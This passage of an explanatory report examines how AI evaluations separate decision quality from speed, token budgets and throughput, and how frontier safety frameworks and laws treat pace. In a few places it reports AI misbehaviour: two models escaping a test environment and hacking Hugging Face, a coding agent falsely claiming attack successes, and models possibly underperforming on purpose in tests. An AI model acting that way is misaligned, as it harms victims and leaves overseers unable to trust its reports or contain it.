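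In the pilot, participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 active hours to reach the performance that participants with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This compares one AI model with another, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger or smaller. The pilot covered only one task, but it was a randomised experiment, whereas METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a company's internal evidence.

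Fixing active human time makes sense if people's attention is scarce, as it is for a researcher with many agents, but it doesn't limit how much the AI does per hour of that attention. Fable 5 might have helped by suggesting better changes to the script, by answering sooner, or by getting more done between instructions. To tell these apart, METR would also have to compare each model's token use and running time. The task favours quick trial and error, because anyone can run the script after a change and see whether it has become faster. The speed-up may be smaller in research where good and bad ideas take longer to tell apart.

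## Whether competence can be separated from speed at all

Every control described so far treats a system's decisions as separate from its speed. Some researchers think a handicap separates the two well enough, while others think they can't be separated because speed is part of what makes a decision good. Another option is to report how scores change with time and computation instead of reporting a single quantity.

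### Handicapping the machine

The argument for handicaps is that a program that wins while acting less often and reacting later than its opponent can't have won because of its action rate or reaction time. Evaluators don't need to know exactly how fast people are, because they can limit the program to speeds well below any reasonable estimate. DeepMind came close to this test when it limited its StarCraft agent to a tenth of the standard action allowance, though that agent played only against other programs.

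*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the inference a theoretical basis. It borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does with that knowledge under practical limits. English speakers who get lost in a long sentence still know the grammar but have run out of working memory. Similarly, babies may drop their toys because of poor motor control rather than ignorance of gravity, since they stare longer, as if surprised, at objects that seem to float.

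Removing a practical limit can also confirm that a difference in competence is real. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Firestone wants researchers to treat machines the same way, by giving machines human limits, giving people the machines' limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. He describes an experiment in which researchers put a model of the human retina in front of image-recognition programs and then altered pictures to fool them. The altered pictures also fooled people who saw them briefly, so part of what had looked like a deep difference in recognition was a difference in eyesight. But nine image-recognition networks did little better than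 chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial, and no human limit could explain the networks' failure.

Firestone's main concern is that superficial limits can hide what machines are capable of. Fast reactions can have the opposite effect, making a machine's decisions look better than they are. He lists calculation speed, superhuman response times and a constant view of the whole map among the advantages that may explain why machines play video games strangely.

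### What a speed cap leaves free

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) lists seven kinds of fairness in games between people and programs. Most of the examples in the last column come from systems discussed earlier.

| Kind of fairness | What the players would have to share | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The same view of the game | The first AlphaStar saw the whole map at once |
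| Output | The same actions, reaction speed and precision | A program can pick a target without aiming a mouse |
| Experience | The same amount of practice | A program can play more games than a person could in a lifetime |
| Knowledge | The same stored information | Deep Blue had tables of openings and endings |
| Compute | The same computing power | Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second |
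| Psychological | The same emotions and fatigue | The *Blade & Soul* agents never needed a break |
| Common sense | The same knowledge of the wider world | A person expects coins to be good and fire to be bad |

Limiting how often or how quickly an agent acts addresses only part of output fairness. For example, OpenAI gave its agents for *Dota 2*, a video game between two teams of five, a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, roughly that of a person. But the agents received the health and attack strength of every unit in sight, which a person can see only by clicking on the units one at a time. They also specified their targets directly, without moving a mouse. Canaan and colleagues cite the researcher Mike Cook, who saw that even with the delay, the agents interrupted spells and combined abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people.

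In April 2019 the agents beat the world champion team, OG. They then played against the public for four days and won 99.4% of their competitive games, although one human team beat them ten times in a row. These defeats suggest the agents' decisions had weaknesses that people could exploit repeatedly. The reaction delay doesn't show how many of the agents' wins came from good decisions and how many from precision and a better view of the game.

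Stored knowledge is harder to equalise than reaction time. Deep Blue's human opponents could have used the same tables of openings, or extra boards to try out moves. Canaan and colleagues point out that if people may use any aid, a person could play the moves a program suggests, and the match would be between two copies of the program. If evaluators instead ban whatever seems unfair in the machine, they could end up banning calculation itself. There is also no agreed unit for comparing computing power. Energy use is hard to compare, though it seems a natural unit, because nobody knows how much of a player's energy goes into the game.

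Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require an artificial human being. This is a strong objection to claims that a program has human-level intelligence because it won a game, but narrower claims can still hold. Which advantages are unfair depends on the contest. Strength is a fair advantage in weightlifting, but it would be unfair to give chess players better pieces for lifting more. An evaluator who wants to know only whether fast actions explain a win can ignore the other differences. To show that better strategy explains it, the evaluator also has to rule out precision, perception and memory.

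### How the best strategy depends on speed

Critics of separation argue that the quality of a plan depends on how fast the player can carry it out. Suppose a StarCraft player can either attack early, which requires rapid control of many soldiers, or build up slowly. The chances of winning are:

| Actions per minute | Early attack | Slow build-up |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 80% | 55% |
| 100 | 20% | 55% |

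A player who can take 300 actions a minute should attack, and a player who can take 100 should build up. If each does so, both have made the best decision available to them, so neither is the better strategist.

Suppose an evaluator caps the fast player at 100 actions a minute. If the player keeps attacking, its win rate falls from 80% to 20%. If it can retrain under the cap, it learns to build up instead and wins 55% of its games. A test that caps the player without retraining it measures only the total fall of 60 points, of which 25 come from the loss of speed and 35 from following a plan made for a faster player.

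Speed also matters in deciding what to do, which is a large part of the skill for StarCraft professionals.

These arguments rule out the idea that a system has the same strategic competence at every speed. DeepMind's experiments support this conclusion, since agents trained under different caps seem to have learned different skills. But evaluators can still compare decisions at a stated speed. For example, at 100 actions a minute, building up is the better choice for anyone. The definition of strategic competence used here therefore includes the time and computation allowed. A system's competence can vary with those limits, so a single number may not describe it.

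### Dennett's slow machine

Some philosophers treat speed as part of intelligence itself. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) calls it "of the essence". He was replying to John Searle, who argued that running a program could never be enough to give a machine a mind. Dennett imagines two machines running the same program, one a million times slower than the other. Both would produce the same answers, but only the fast one could guide a body through the world. If the fast machine needed half a second to decide to step away from a car, the slow one would need nearly six days. Dennett thinks we might reasonably call only the fast one a mind.

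Dennett thinks speed matters only relative to the surroundings. If important events happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. On this view, a program's intelligence depends partly on the world it has to act in.

This is a good reason to count speed in a test of driving or fighting. But it doesn't show that speed and decisions are inseparable, because the two machines in the thought experiment make identical decisions. The slow one would do just as well if the outside world slowed down to match. Dennett doubted whether slowing down the world made sense, but evaluators do it whenever they pause a game while a model thinks.

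Two different models are harder to compare using pauses than two copies of one program, because a pause sets no limit on how long each model can think, and one may use far more computation than the other.

### Block's lookup table

Dennett's slow machine has a good program but answers too late. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagines a machine that gives good answers without any thought. Its programmers have written down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side talks sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness came from the programmers.

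He compares it with a man who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's play is brilliant, but it is no evidence that he can play chess.

Nobody could build the full table of conversations. Block estimates, on arbitrary assumptions, that there are about 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. But he only needs the machine to be logically possible, because he wants to show that sensible answers don't by themselves prove intelligence.

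A limit on tokens or thinking time would not reveal that a machine was only looking up stored answers in a table if the lookup were fast enough, because the programmers did the thinking beforehand. Real systems resemble this machine to some extent, since developers can replace search during play with more training. But a trained chess network, unlike a lookup table, can play well in positions it has never seen.

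One reply is to include efficiency in the definition of intelligence. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search, in which every extra step multiplies the work. Block answers that a compressed version of his table might qualify if a system only has to postpone the explosion until the test is over. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, because human thinking may only postpone it too. He adds that anyone who gives this reply accepts his main point, that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers.

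*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processing, shows its lack of intelligence. If that is right, a good enough test could expose the machine without anyone looking inside it. Unfamiliar problems are the obvious choice for such a test, because stored answers don't help with them.

Strategic competence, as defined here, is relative to the knowledge a system has. If a machine has stored every answer, its success is evidence of knowledge but little evidence of how well it decides. To apply this distinction to a real model, an evaluator would need to know what the model had memorised, which is often unclear.

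### Reporting the whole curve

If competence depends on the limits, evaluators can simply report scores over a range of limits. McFadyen and colleagues recommend this for language models, with the token budget, the feedback, the number of submissions and the division into long or short attempts treated as part of the definition of the measurement. Readers could then look up results under the conditions that interest them. Results at small budgets show what people with few resources could do with a model, and those at large budgets show what a well-funded group could do.

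This approach avoids arguments about whether fast control counts as strategy, but it can require many tests. Five settings each for tokens, attempts, deadlines and reaction delays make 625 combinations.

Token budgets are easy to vary, because evaluators can use one long run to score a model at every smaller budget. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) applies this method to six models on four mathematics benchmarks, with limits from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Evaluators can't use a single run to test different reaction delays, because a late action changes everything that happens afterwards.

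People often want to know which system is better, and a full set of curves doesn't settle that either. Sometimes one ranking holds at every budget, and it is possible to check whether it does.

### A test for parallel curves

Let *S* be the share of tasks that a model solves with a given budget. Its logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

logit(*S*) = ln(*S* / (1 − *S*))

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 75% has 1.1 and 90% has 2.2. Now suppose that every model's results fit

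logit(*S*) = *a*(model) + *b*(budget)

where *a* is a fixed number for each model and *b* depends only on the budget. Raising the budget then multiplies every model's odds of success by the same factor. The curves are parallel on the logit scale, and the gap between any two models is the same at every budget. Evaluators can then rank the models by *a* without mentioning a budget. The number plays much the same role as ability in van der Linden's model of exams.

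Logits are useful because the same change in the odds of success moves a percentage score less near 0% and 100%. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, Qwen3-Next-80B scored 88.0% with 32,000 tokens, 77.3% with 16,000 and 60.2% with 8,000. Its score fell 10.7 points with the first halving of the token budget and 17.1 with the second, which makes the second look much more harmful. But its odds of success fell by 54% and then by 56%, so each halving had nearly the same effect on the logit scale.

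Here is an example in which two models fail the test:

| Model | Small budget | Large budget | Logit at small budget | Logit at large budget | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 35% | −0.85 | −0.62 | +0.23 |
| B | 15% | 60% | −1.73 | +0.41 | +2.14 |

The larger budget multiplies model A's odds by 1.26 and model B's by 8.5, raising B's score from 15% to 60%. If the curves were parallel, B's odds would also be multiplied by 1.26, and its score would rise only to 18%. The curves cross, since A is 0.89 logits ahead at the small budget and 1.02 behind at the large one.

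If the budgets are 1 million and 10 million tokens, and the logits rise steadily with the logarithm of the budget, the models tie at about 2.9 million tokens, where both score 32%. A scores higher below that budget and B above it, so which model is better depends on the budget chosen.

Curves can also differ in slope without crossing. If B had risen from 35% to 80%, it would have been ahead of A at both budgets. Evaluators could rank B first in that range, but they could not say how much better it was without naming a budget.

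A crossing between two models' performance curves is a firmer finding than a difference in slope, because it doesn't depend on the scale. Suppose one model improves from 50% to 60% and another from 80% to 90%. They gain equally in percentage points, but the second gains twice as much in logits, so whether evaluators call the curves parallel depends on the scale they choose. But if one model is ahead at one budget and behind at another, changing the scale can't put either model ahead at both.

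Passing the test doesn't prove that *a* measures strategic competence. Suppose the same model runs on two computers, one twice as fast as the other, and each doubling of the time allowed multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The curves of score against time are then parallel, with the faster computer always ahead, but the curves of score against tokens are identical. A ranking that holds at every deadline may therefore still reflect only a difference in speed.

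### What published curves show

McFadyen and colleagues summarise each model's curve by its score at the largest budget and by how steeply it rises once the model has begun to solve tasks. They compared six models on each of five benchmarks, which gives 15 pairs of a newer and an older model. Their rank correlations imply these counts:

| Benchmark | Pairs in which the newer model scored higher at the largest budget | Pairs in which the newer model's curve was steeper |
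|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 14 | 12 |
| TerminalBench | 14 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13 | 8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 10 | 9 |
| HealthBench | 8 | 7 |

If slope had nothing to do with release date, the newer model would still have the steeper curve in 12 or more of the 15 pairs about 7% of the time, so this result is weak evidence on any one benchmark. But the pattern is much clearer among the ten models tested on the hacking tasks, where the newer model's curve is steeper in nearly every pair.

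On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking tasks, the gap between old and new models tends to widen as the budget grows. Newer models also tend to start solving tasks at smaller budgets, so the claim that they generally make better decisions holds over most of the range. But any specific lead in points holds only at the budget where someone measured it. On Humanity's Last Exam, newer models scored higher, but their curves were not consistently steeper. The curves may be parallel, but data from six models, with slopes measured in percentage points, isn't enough to confirm that.

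A general trend across models can hide cases where two models swap rank as their token budget changes. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) tests four models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on three reasoning benchmarks at budgets from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The best model changed with the budget on all three benchmarks, so none of the four can be called the best reasoner without specifying the budget.

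These budgets are far smaller than the ones McFadyen and colleagues used. At 64 tokens, or about 50 words, a model has to answer with almost no written reasoning. The study also calculated how well the four models would do together if someone could always pick one that answered correctly whenever at least one did. This helped most at small budgets, which suggests that the models were failing on different questions, a pattern that a single number for each model can't show.

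Some differences in slope come from how much models write. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, average length without a tight limit ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini 3 Flash to 18,099 for Qwen 3.6 Plus, and models that wrote more generally lost accuracy faster as the limit shrank. But the researchers applied the limits only after the models had finished, and a wordy model might have written less if given the limit beforehand. A crossing in data like these may therefore reflect how much the models write more than how well they reason.

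*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the international tests of the two unnamed models, E and F. On Intercode, the easier set of hacking tasks, Model F solved more than half with only 125,000 tokens, and its curve was steeper than Model E's. But the choice of benchmark affected success rates more than any other factor in the study, so a ranking that holds at every budget on one benchmark may not hold on another.

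Rankings reverse most clearly between systems that work at very different speeds. On METR's engineering problems, AI agents were well ahead of human experts after two hours and well behind after 32. In Lin and Wang's tests, the fast model Jev did better than GPT-6 Astra on average, but much worse when the situation changed only every eight seconds. Any claim about which of these was better has to specify the time allowed.

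Human chess players come much closer to a single ranking. They finish in nearly the same order in blitz as in slow games, although the gaps between them are smaller in blitz, probably because people think at broadly similar speeds and each has only one brain. AI systems differ from people, and from one another, far more in speed and in how many copies can run, so there is less reason to expect one ranking to hold at every time limit.

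## How capability thresholds refer to speed

Leading AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe the abilities they would consider dangerous in their most advanced models and what they will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published one. A company that decides a model has crossed a capability threshold has to protect it better, restrict its use or, in some cases, stop developing it.

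OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs tighter security during development and, for the biological and cyber categories, safeguards against misuse before release. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. OpenAI had not specified those safeguards when it published the framework, so it promised to halt further development until it had.

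That promise became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while some work on Astra continued under stricter controls. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold.

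Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has weaker consequences than before. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pausing if it could not protect a model adequately. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December.

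Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company releases a model that has crossed a threshold only after an internal body judges the remaining risk acceptable. The framework also recommends a level of security for each threshold to stop people from stealing the model.

### Ability, help and pace

The companies define thresholds by what a model can do, how much it helps people, or how fast an outcome arrives. The table paraphrases the main thresholds.

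| Company | What a model can do | How much it helps people | How fast an outcome arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help; make a biological weapon from start to finish without human help; do AI research at a superhuman level | Enable novices to make known biological or chemical weapons; enable experts to develop new ones; give every OpenAI researcher the equivalent of a skilled engineer as an assistant | A generation of AI progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
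| Anthropic | Replace all the company's researchers and research engineers; carry out sabotage, given the access and trust it has | Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons; stand in for scarce experts in developing new ones | AI progress at twice the normal rate |
| Google DeepMind | Automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI; evade basic oversight; change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale | Help people carry out much more harmful attacks, using weapons of mass destruction or computers | AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

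All three companies mention speed only in their thresholds for AI research. In its announcement about Astra, OpenAI warned of cyberattacks "at unprecedented speed and scale", but its Critical threshold for cybersecurity doesn't mention speed. A model that took a month to find each flaw could still meet that threshold if it found enough flaws in enough systems.

OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity refers to throughput. A model reaches this threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks against moderately well-defended targets. Such a model need not be cleverer than a human hacker. OpenAI says it is concerned that automation could greatly increase the volume of existing kinds of attack.

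Scale and cost also affect whether OpenAI tracks a danger. A danger qualifies only if nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". An attack that was already possible can therefore qualify if AI makes it much cheaper or lets people carry it out far more often.

Thresholds based on help can include speed and throughput without naming them. Google DeepMind asks whether a model adds to the "expected harm" from attacks, compared with a world without generative AI. If attackers make *N* attempts, each with probability *p* of success and average damage *D*, then

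expected harm = *N* × *p* × *D*

Doubling any of the three doubles the expected harm. A model might raise *p* by giving better advice, or raise *N* by halving the work each attempt takes. Both count equally towards the threshold, although only better advice involves the model making better decisions.

Google DeepMind also considers speed when it chooses safeguards. It recommends against very costly security for models that are good at manipulating people, partly because the harm would develop relatively slowly, giving society time to respond.

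### Three tests for faster AI research

A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement in either of two ways. The first, which OpenAI calls the leading indicator, is to be a superhuman research agent. The second, the lagging indicator, is to cause a generation of progress in a fifth of the wall-clock time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take four weeks at the required pace instead of about 20.

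The lagging indicator doesn't separate strategic competence from speed or throughput, which is an advantage for this threshold. OpenAI fears that new abilities and risks will appear faster than people can oversee them, and overseers would have equally little time whether the progress came from better ideas, faster models or a large number of mediocre assistants. The leading indicator is more ambiguous because OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman". An agent that only matched a good scientist but worked 100 times as fast might or might not qualify.

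The other companies' tests differ in how much acceleration they require and what they compare it with:

| Company | Required acceleration | Compared with | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Five times as fast | The pace in 2024 | The acceleration lasts several months |
| Anthropic | Twice as fast | The pace the company would expect without major help from AI, and the fastest extended pace it has seen without such help | Automation is a plausible main cause, and progress seems likely to accelerate further |
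| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates | People have used the model to accelerate AI development |

Anthropic can act on a pace that it expects but has not yet observed, whereas Google DeepMind's wording refers to an acceleration that has already happened. Google DeepMind's framework also attributes the likely acceleration to systems of models built into how a company works, rather than to a single model. If so, pace depends on the company as well as the model, and the same model might meet the threshold at a company with abundant chips and well-organised research but not at a smaller competitor.

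Anthropic has revised its definition of acceleration several times. In February 2026, its policy referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. Anthropic (2026) explains in its revision notes that readers could take this to mean either doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. The company meant the pace of progress, which doesn't necessarily double when researchers' productivity does.

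The current policy illustrates what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computation and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Fitting two years of such progress into one would produce an 81-fold gain (9²). By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's fivefold acceleration would produce a gain of about 59,000-fold (9⁵) if it lasted a full year.

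In July, Anthropic also decided how to treat cases where AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual rate because new ideas were harder to find, but AI doubled it back to normal. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the overall rate would be unchanged. It wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and progress at a steady rate might continue without accelerating. But the company would then depend heavily on AI for its research without having met this test. It could still cross the threshold if its models became able to replace all its researchers.

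### Criticism of OpenAI's self-improvement threshold

The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's fivefold test comes too late and that nobody can measure it. If "several months" means six, and progress runs at five times its old speed throughout, the company will have made two and a half years' progress before the test is met. The post estimates about three years. It contrasts this with Anthropic's twofold test, which should detect acceleration earlier, although crossing that threshold doesn't automatically halt development.

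The post objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, give a way to compare one release with another, or specify the number of months. These gaps matter because companies can choose when to release a model and what to call it. A company could appear to slow down by releasing two improvements together, or to speed up by releasing them separately.

A more exact test could use METR's time horizons, which are now doubling almost twice as fast as they did up to early 2025. A threshold set at a twofold acceleration would therefore be close to triggering, while a fivefold threshold would require horizons to double about every 41 days. This assumes that time horizons are accepted as the measure of progress, and both companies also ask whether AI itself caused the acceleration.

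OpenAI's framework partly addresses the objection that the test would trigger too late. The company presents the test as a lagging indicator, alongside a leading one that could trigger first. It also has a High threshold, meant to prompt large investments in safety and security before models become Critical. Requiring several months of faster progress also reduces the chance that one unusually quick release will trigger a halt. But the leading indicator gives early warning only if OpenAI can recognise a superhuman research agent when it has one, and the only safeguard the framework lists for the High level of self-improvement is tighter security.

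OpenAI's treatment of Astra is somewhat reassuring, because the company tightened controls when it could no longer rule out the Critical level, without waiting for proof. It has also said that it will revise the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would apply even if a model had not met any speed threshold.

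Thresholds based on ability can be just as hard to apply. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), reporting for Fortune, asked safety experts whether this met the Critical cyber threshold. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, thought a plain reading suggested it did. But he noted that the threshold requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether these flaws qualified. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about it.

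Anthropic had reported a similar difficulty in February. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's earlier AI research threshold, but said that confidently ruling this possibility out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

The forum post proposes that OpenAI halt development when METR's 50% time horizon exceeds two months, with an independent body making the decision. According to the post, self-improvement was the only tracked danger without any outside evaluators in OpenAI's published safety assessment of GPT-5.5. The newsletter commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google DeepMind too for relying on internal judgement.

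A limit on the time horizon would replace a test of pace with a test of ability, because the horizon doesn't depend on how long the AI takes. Models could also reach the limit fairly soon. If leading models can already complete tasks that take a person a week and the current doubling time holds, they would complete tasks that take two working months in about a year. Evaluators would need much longer tasks to measure a horizon that long properly.

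### What the laws require

According to GovAI, company frameworks were a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

Of these, the EU Code comes closest to addressing speed. It lists high velocity, meaning harm could develop faster than people can respond, as a characteristic that can contribute to systemic risk. Its description of cyber risk includes the scaling of attacks. But companies set their own capability thresholds under the Code, and it gives no figure for what speed would be too high.

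SB 53 requires large developers to publish the capability thresholds they use but sets none itself. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with weapons, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developers' control. The definition is based on what models do or help people do, rather than how fast they work. The RAISE Act takes much the same approach. Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but neither specifies how much computation evaluators must allow during a test.

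Future laws may regulate pace directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposes legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without human researchers. Anthropic also plans to publish its own policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In its October roadmap, the company treats the speed of research as a separate question from whether a particular model is safe to release.

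### How much computation the tests must allow

A threshold has little meaning unless evaluators know how much effort to put into bringing out the model's best performance. This effort, called elicitation, includes giving the model larger token budgets and repeated attempts.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the effort that potential attackers would make, because it had found that specific methods could become outdated. It also admitted that some past tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-*N*, in which a model makes several attempts and the evaluator keeps the best. In its current policy, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate risks but sets no amount of computation.

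When testing a model, Google DeepMind seeks to use "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" (scaffolding is another name for a harness) to account for the systems that people are likely to build with it. It accepts that outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than its own evaluators do, except in AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google does. For AI research, it may also judge a model by how much the company's own research has sped up.

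OpenAI aims to measure "the full extent" of a model's capabilities. If a model deliberately underperforms in tests, OpenAI's evaluators must overcome this or assume a conservative upper bound on what it can do. Even a cooperative model's full capabilities can be hard to measure. Scores on AISI's hacking tests, for example, were still rising at 50 million tokens.

The EU Code has the most detailed rules. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what relevant attackers could manage. This can include adjusting the computation a model uses during a test. Signatories must also give evaluators enough computation for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, but they can decide how much is enough.

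Some thresholds imply a budget. Anthropic asks whether models could replace its researchers at a cost "within a factor of 5", while Google DeepMind asks whether they could replace a team at about the same cost. Suppose a researcher costs $500,000 a year. Under Anthropic's rule, the AI replacement could cost up to $2.5 million. That would buy 50 billion tokens a year at $50 per million, the average price in Willison's estimate for OpenAI's mathematics runs. This is enough for 1,000 attempts at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens each. A model that fails within one such attempt could still meet the threshold by working longer or running many copies.

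For most other thresholds, the evaluator's choice of budget can decide the result. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Suppose a company treats a success rate of 20% as the sign that a model has crossed a threshold, and each doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points, roughly as AISI found for hacking tasks. The company would then report:

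| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | Not crossed |
| 10 million | 17.5% | Not crossed |
| 20 million | 23% | Crossed |
| 50 million | 30% | Crossed |

The model reaches the threshold at about 14 million tokens. If two companies honestly tested the same model, one with 10 million tokens and the other with 20 million, only the second would have to add safeguards.

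The number of attempts matters in the same way. If each attempt at a task uses 2 million tokens and has an independent 5% chance of success, ten attempts have a 40% chance of at least one success. In this example, a single longer attempt using the same total of 20 million tokens succeeds 23% of the time. A real attacker might not get ten tries, because a failed attack can alert the defenders.

AISI wants evaluators to report their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a poor result reflects a weak model or a tightly restricted test. Companies could also write the budget into the threshold, for example by specifying what a model can do with $10,000 of computation. The right amount would depend on the threat, since a government can afford far more tokens than a lone criminal.

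## Which kind of capability matters for which danger

Extra tokens help more with some kinds of harm than with others. Someone attacking thousands of computers can reach more of them with every extra copy of a model, but faster answers don't make cells in a laboratory grow faster.

### Biological weapons

A biological weapons project needs both thinking and laboratory work, and a language model can speed up only the thinking. Suppose planning takes *P* weeks, each try in the laboratory takes *L* weeks, and each try succeeds with probability *p*. The expected time is

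*P* + *L* / *p*

If a project needs 4 weeks of planning, each attempt then takes 16 weeks, and half of all attempts succeed, the project takes 36 weeks on average. A model that made planning ten times as fast would cut this to 32.4 weeks. A model that didn't speed up planning but gave advice that raised the success rate to 80% would cut it to 24 weeks. Better guidance therefore matters more than faster guidance whenever laboratory work takes up most of the time. Extra copies of the model let more people get advice at once, but they don't add people to do the laboratory work.

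Researchers have run trials to see how much AI guidance helps novices. In 2025, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those who could use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of virology tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

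So a good written plan seems to be only part of what a novice lacks, though the two trials differed in too many ways to compare directly. Both used models that are now far out of date. The laboratory trial also can't separate better advice from saved time, because someone who got further by the deadline may have had better instructions or may have found them sooner. To tell these apart, researchers would have to record how long each step took and why attempts failed.

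### Cyberattacks

Speed and throughput matter much more in computer attacks, because they involve no delay like waiting for cells to grow. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few decision points in each attack. At its busiest, the agent made thousands of requests, often several a second.

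The hackers relied mostly on widely available tools and broke into only a small number of their targets. Claude also sometimes claimed successes it hadn't had, such as finding passwords that turned out not to work. Speed and throughput let a small team try many more targets than it could have handled by itself, without needing new techniques.

Speed also helps attackers after a software company releases a patch, because they can study the patch to learn what the flaw was. Suppose organisations take 10 days to install it. Attackers who need 12 days to work out how to exploit the flaw are too late, while those who need 2 days have 8 days to use it. Running ten times as many copies of the AI wouldn't help the slower attackers unless they could divide the work among the copies.

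Finding and exploiting unknown flaws takes more skill. An attacker who discovers one in widely used software can use it against every system running that software, so an advance in strategic competence also makes each extra copy of the model more dangerous. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and found that the ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Finding flaws may depend more on throughput, because many copies can search different programs at the same time.

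### Returns to extra AI researchers

AI research is harder to analyse because all three advantages feed into the same output. A simple model is

output = quality × speed × copies^*p*

where *p* is less than 1. Researchers who work side by side sometimes duplicate each other's work, have to coordinate, and often need one result before they can start on the next, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. The value of *p* determines how much:

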